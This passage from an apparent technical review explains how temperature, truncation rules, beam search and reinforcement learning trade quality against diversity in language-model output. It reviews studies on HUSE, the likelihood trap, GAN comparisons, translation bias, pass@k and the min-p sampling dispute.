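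HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so it is 1 when human and machine texts are indistinguishable and 0 when the classifier is always right. Calculating it from the human ratings alone gives a quality score. If adding the model's probabilities makes the classifier more accurate, the improvement must come from human texts that the model rarely writes. The diversity score is therefore 1 plus HUSE minus quality.

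| Task | Temperature | Quality | Diversity | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News headlines | 1 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| News headlines | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies | 1 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies | 0.7 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Lowering the temperature greatly improved human ratings in both tasks. However, HUSE halved for headlines because the model became very unlikely to write unusual ones such as "NFL's Bills shake up front office". For chat replies, the gain in quality and the loss in diversity nearly cancelled out. Each score is based on 100 human and 100 machine sentences. Raters judged how typical the texts were, and a lower temperature makes text more typical almost by definition, so the quality scores may overstate how much the texts improved.

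In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) had 146 people rate the quality of 100 GPT-2 continuations that ranged from very improbable to very probable. Ratings rose with probability up to a point and then fell, a pattern they call the likelihood trap. Ratings peaked at a log-probability of −58 for 30 tokens, an average probability of about 0.14 per token. A continuation of a football report at −74 was sensible, while one at −14 mostly repeated the prompt. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of plain samples were more probable than the peak, so among plain samples higher probability nearly always meant higher ratings. The trap matters mainly for decoders that favour the most probable text.

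The study then compared decoding rules at equal entropy, using more than 38,000 paired ratings. This avoids a problem with comparisons at a single setting, where one rule may look better only because it allows less variety. For every rule, quality fell as entropy rose. Temperature, top-k and nucleus sampling were about equally good at high entropy, but at low entropy nucleus sampling did best and temperature worst. The choice of rule therefore mattered less than how much variety it allowed, except at low entropy.

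### Comparing whole curves

Comparing two models by a single quality score and a single diversity score often doesn't show which is better, because each model may score higher on one measure. Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018), in *Language GANs Falling Short*, solved this by running each model at many temperatures and plotting quality against diversity. A model whose curve lies above another's everywhere has higher quality at any level of diversity a user might want.

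Caccia and colleagues applied the method to generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network writes text and a second tries to tell it from human text. Many researchers had hoped that GANs would outperform likelihood training, because they learn from their own output and so avoid exposure bias. The evidence for GANs was mostly about quality. On an artificial language, where researchers can calculate each sentence's true probability, the best published GAN had an average negative log-probability of 6.91 (lower is better), compared with 9.40 for a likelihood-trained model. Lowering the likelihood-trained model's temperature to 0.4 reduced its score to 5.50. At a temperature near zero, the score fell to 4.58, but the model wrote the same sentence every time.

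On news text, the likelihood model at a temperature of 0.8 beat LeakGAN, a prominent GAN, in both quality (BLEU of 0.32 against 0.27) and diversity (Self-BLEU of 0.41 against 0.51, where lower is more diverse). Another GAN, SeqGAN, had a BLEU of only 0.09 but a better Self-BLEU of 0.27, so ranking it against the likelihood model required the full curves of quality against diversity. On those curves, likelihood training beat every GAN tested on news at every level of diversity. The GANs had lower entropy, which had made their sentences look better in tests of quality alone.

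However, BLEU is a poor guide to the quality of free text. Caccia and colleagues found that sentences with the same BLEU as real news often made little sense. In *Training language GANs from Scratch* (2019), a newer GAN scored slightly better than likelihood training on an embedding-based measure but worse on one based on language models. Even a comparison of whole curves can therefore give different results depending on the measures used.

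Later studies have adapted the method to sampling rules. *Control the Temperature* (2025) ranks rules by the area under the curve and counts variety only among correct answers, so nonsense doesn't raise the score. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) draws a pool of texts and then picks a varied subset. No setting of a rival method beat it on both quality and diversity under any of seven diversity measures. But the paper measured quality by the model's own log-probability, which its sampling method tries to raise and which is a doubtful guide to quality.

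### The price of a higher BLEU score

Translation systems have usually gained accuracy by giving up variety. Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, found that beam search or greedy choice scored 14 BLEU points higher than plain sampling from the same model. But the system then produced only one fixed translation per sentence, and its word frequencies were further from those of human translators than with plain sampling. A simple classifier could tell beam search output from human translations more than 60 per cent of the time, but it could not tell plain samples from human translations.

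Only part of the 14-point gap is a loss of accuracy, because BLEU penalises a correct synonym if the human translator chose another word. Suppose again that translators write "start", "begin" and "commence" with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. A system that always writes "start" matches the human word 60 per cent of the time, while a model that varies exactly as the translators do matches it only 44.5 per cent of the time, although it makes no mistakes. The rest of the gap reflects errors, which are common in samples from real systems.

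Beam search also omitted "she" and "her" more often than sampling did. To compare the two methods at the same BLEU score, Roberts and colleagues used beam search on a German–English model trained for only a third of a pass through the data, and plain sampling on a fully trained model. Both scored 16.2. Where the human translation had "she", the sampled translations also had it 35 per cent of the time, and the beam search translations 4 per cent. For "her", the figures were 33 and 2 per cent.

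This comparison exaggerates the effect of search, because a barely trained model may itself be strongly biased toward the more common pronoun. The fully trained models are a fairer test. When the researchers lowered the temperature or switched to beam search, the share of masculine pronouns rose in English. In German the feminine share rose, because "sie" can mean "she", "they" or "you" and so is more common than "er" (he). In both languages, search increased the share of the more common form, as it did in the test with invented word variants.

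Roberts and colleagues also examined label smoothing, a common training technique that moves some of the target probability from the correct word to the whole vocabulary, in equal shares. It made plain samples clearly worse but had little effect on beam search, so developers who looked only at beam search output would not have noticed the harm. Label smoothing may also explain some of the excess spread in probability that Ott and colleagues found in translation models. Roberts and colleagues regard such a spread as an obvious consequence of the technique, but Ott and colleagues do not say whether they used it.

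### When variety raises accuracy

If a user can check answers, variety can make a correct one easier to find. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* per attempt solves it at least once in *k* independent attempts with probability

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose model A solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, while model B solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, B has the higher average success rate, 45 per cent against 10. With 100 attempts per problem, A almost certainly solves both, while B still solves only one.

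Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers did better than their base models with a single attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one set of science problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 per cent more than the trained version when each had 128 attempts. During one training run, success at the first attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while success within 256 attempts fell.

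Less random output explains only part of the gap between the trained model and the base model. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its results improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. A higher temperature could not restore solutions that training had made very improbable. But training on reasoning written by a stronger model raised the success rate however many attempts the model was given.

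A correct final answer can be a lucky guess, and a lucky guess becomes more likely over hundreds of attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if the reasoning was also correct. By that standard, reinforcement learning improved results at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem of lucky guesses and read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing also can't explain their programming results, because a guessed program would hardly ever pass all the tests. The possibility of lucky guesses therefore weakens their evidence from mathematics more than their overall finding.

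Two results from 2026 suggest that the loss is common but avoidable. In *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026), standard reinforcement learning halved the embedding distance among a Qwen2.5 model's correct answers to school mathematics problems, from 0.032 to 0.016, so the lost variety was not only among errors. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a base model was given a teacher's guidance on problems it could barely solve or not solve at all, then trained with reinforcement learning. Success rose both at the first attempt and within 256 attempts for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. This fits Yue and colleagues' result with a stronger model's reasoning, where the new solutions also came from a teacher.

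Generating many attempts helps only if the user can recognise the right one. A programmer can run each attempt through a test suite, but a person who asks a chatbot a medical question usually can't tell which answer is right, so success at the first attempt matters most to them.

### The dispute over min-p sampling

*Turning Up the Heat* (2024) claimed that a better truncation rule, min-p sampling, could provide both variety and accuracy. Min-p discards words whose probability is below a set fraction of the top word's. In the opening example, at a temperature of 2, the three valid words have probabilities of 8.3, 2.2 and 1.5 per cent, and each invalid word has less than 0.01 per cent. Min-p with a fraction of 0.05 sets the threshold at 0.4 per cent and keeps only the three valid words, while top-p at 0.9 also keeps nearly 8,900 invalid ones.

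The advantage depends on the temperature, though. At a temperature of 1, the same min-p setting has a threshold of 4.5 per cent and discards the third valid word, whereas top-p at 0.99 would keep all three.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined the evidence and concluded that min-p had no advantage in quality, diversity or the balance between them. The original study had left out a third of its human ratings, those for plain temperature sampling. It had also pooled all conditions, including one with a very poor top-p setting, into a single test. Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 separate tests on the ratings for the high-diversity settings. Min-p was significantly better in five, but after correction for the number of tests it was significantly better in only one, which compared its quality with that of sampling without truncation at a temperature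 of 3.

Min-p's inventors then ran a second human study. Min-p scored highest in some conditions, but every sampling rule scored lower in those conditions than at more moderate settings. A user who wanted the best stories would have chosen a lower temperature.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested the rules on school mathematics, using nine model sizes, 31 temperatures and six settings for each truncation rule. When every rule had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p was generally no better than the others, though it was ahead for two of 12 models in a rerun with a different prompt format. A test with one right answer per question is weak evidence about creative writing. The human tests had only 53 participants and used a strict correction, so they could have missed a small advantage, but they do refute the claim that min-p was consistently better.

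Later comparisons have not settled the matter. *XTC* (2026) tested Gemma 3 27B on 24 creative prompts and found a distinct-2 of 0.60 for min-p and 0.54 for top-p. Model judges also preferred min-p. The paper's own rule, which removes some of the most probable words rather than the least probable, did better than either, and combining it with min-p did best. But the comparison used only one setting each of min-p and top-p and had no human ratings, so it does not answer Schaeffer and colleagues' objections. In *Min-k Sampling* (2026), people compared 200 pairs of texts from two newer truncation rules. They preferred one rule 75 times and the other 67 times, with 58 ties, and the difference was not significant. Differences between reasonable truncation rules seem small, as they were in Zhang and colleagues' comparison at equal entropy.

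### When uniform answers are better

More variety isn't always desirable even if it costs nothing. Some questions have only one answer, and technical terms should stay the same throughout a text. Zhang and colleagues express the difference between tasks with a weight λ on diversity:

$$G=Q+\lambda H$$

*Q* is the average human rating of the outputs, and *H* is their entropy. λ should be large where people want variety, as in stories or conversation. Zhang and colleagues set λ near zero for translation because correctness comes first. Verine and colleagues likewise consider precision essential for programs and coverage the priority for creative writing. But the task alone doesn't determine how much variety is useful, since a programmer with a test suite and 100 attempts benefits from different approaches.

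In some tasks, variety lowers average quality no matter how good the model is. Suppose a request has three acceptable answers, which readers would rate 9, 8 and 7 out of 10. A perfect model that always gives the best answer averages 9, and one that gives all three equally often averages 8. A user may accept that one-point loss for the sake of variety.

In the opening example, by contrast, the three valid words could all be equally good, and the mistakes at high temperatures come entirely from the 1 per cent of probability that the model gave to invalid words. A model without that 1 per cent could use all three words equally often and never make a mistake. In the US states task, using the number of valid words to set the cutoff removed the loss of accuracy without changing the model. For such tasks, a quality-diversity curve describes the model and its decoder more than the task, and a better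 model would have a higher curve.
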